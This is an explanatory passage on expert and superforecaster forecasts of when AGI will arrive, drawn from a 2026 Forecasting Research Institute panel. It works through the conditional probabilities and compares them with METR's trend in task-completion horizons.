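The expert panel expects a much longer wait than the extrapolation might suggest. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel's members how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI existed by the institute's definition. The median expert said 80 per cent. If this happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also said 80 per cent and, if it happened, expected it in 2047.

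People who quote the panel as predicting AGI by 2050 leave out the condition attached to that forecast. The panel gave the condition an 80 per cent chance of being met and, if it is met, gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2039 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. Multiplying these figures gives an overall chance of 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050, reaching 50 per cent in the late 2050s. The result is approximate, because the median answers to two questions may not come from the same person.

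A 50 per cent horizon of one working year in 2028 would not prove the panel wrong, because a system could complete half of all year-long software tasks and still be worse than the best tenth of professionals in some other occupation. But the panel also expected slower progress on software than METR's current pace implies. It did not expect 80 per cent success on eight-hour tasks until 2030, while at METR's pace models would reach that level about five months after the Mythos result of May 2026.

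The panel answered four months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so its members may now give earlier dates. More evidence may not bring their estimates much closer together. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.
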